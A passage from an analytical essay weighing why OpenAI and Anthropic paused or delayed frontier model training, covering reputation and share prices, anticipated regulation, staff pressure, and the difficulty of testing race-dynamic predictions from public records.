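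Reputation is another possible motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the shares then rose by 8 per cent. Investors might have valued a reputation for caution more than six weeks of training. But Tech Trenches notes that funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

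Companies may also have paused because they expected new laws or lawsuits. A company that has paused may be better able to influence a law or defend itself in court after an accident. If they did pause for this reason, the prospect of an external rule changed their behaviour before any legislature had passed one, and the pause was not wholly self-organised. Employees also put pressure on the companies. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. A company that ignored them might lose people it could not easily replace.

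We have no comparison case that would separate these explanations. Every frontier company has rivals, so we cannot see how long one would pause if nobody could overtake it. The companies also face similar expectations from investors, similar public concern and many of the same laws. In principle, researchers could compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold of computing power, but there are so few companies near the frontier that one unusually cautious chief executive could determine the result.

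We also can't infer much from the order of events. Anthropic released a new model in the same month that OpenAI paused, but it had probably prepared the release long before, so the timing doesn't show that it was taking advantage of a rival's caution. Amodei gave reasons other than OpenAI's restraint for Anthropic's later delay, and both companies were reacting to the same rapid advances in AI.

The public record also makes companies look careful more often than they are. A company has good reasons to announce a pause and few reasons to announce that it shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model. The first prediction of the race models, that shortcuts spread from one company to another, is therefore the hardest to check from press releases and published policies. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to check it, if companies let them see decisions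 as they are made and let them publish what they find.
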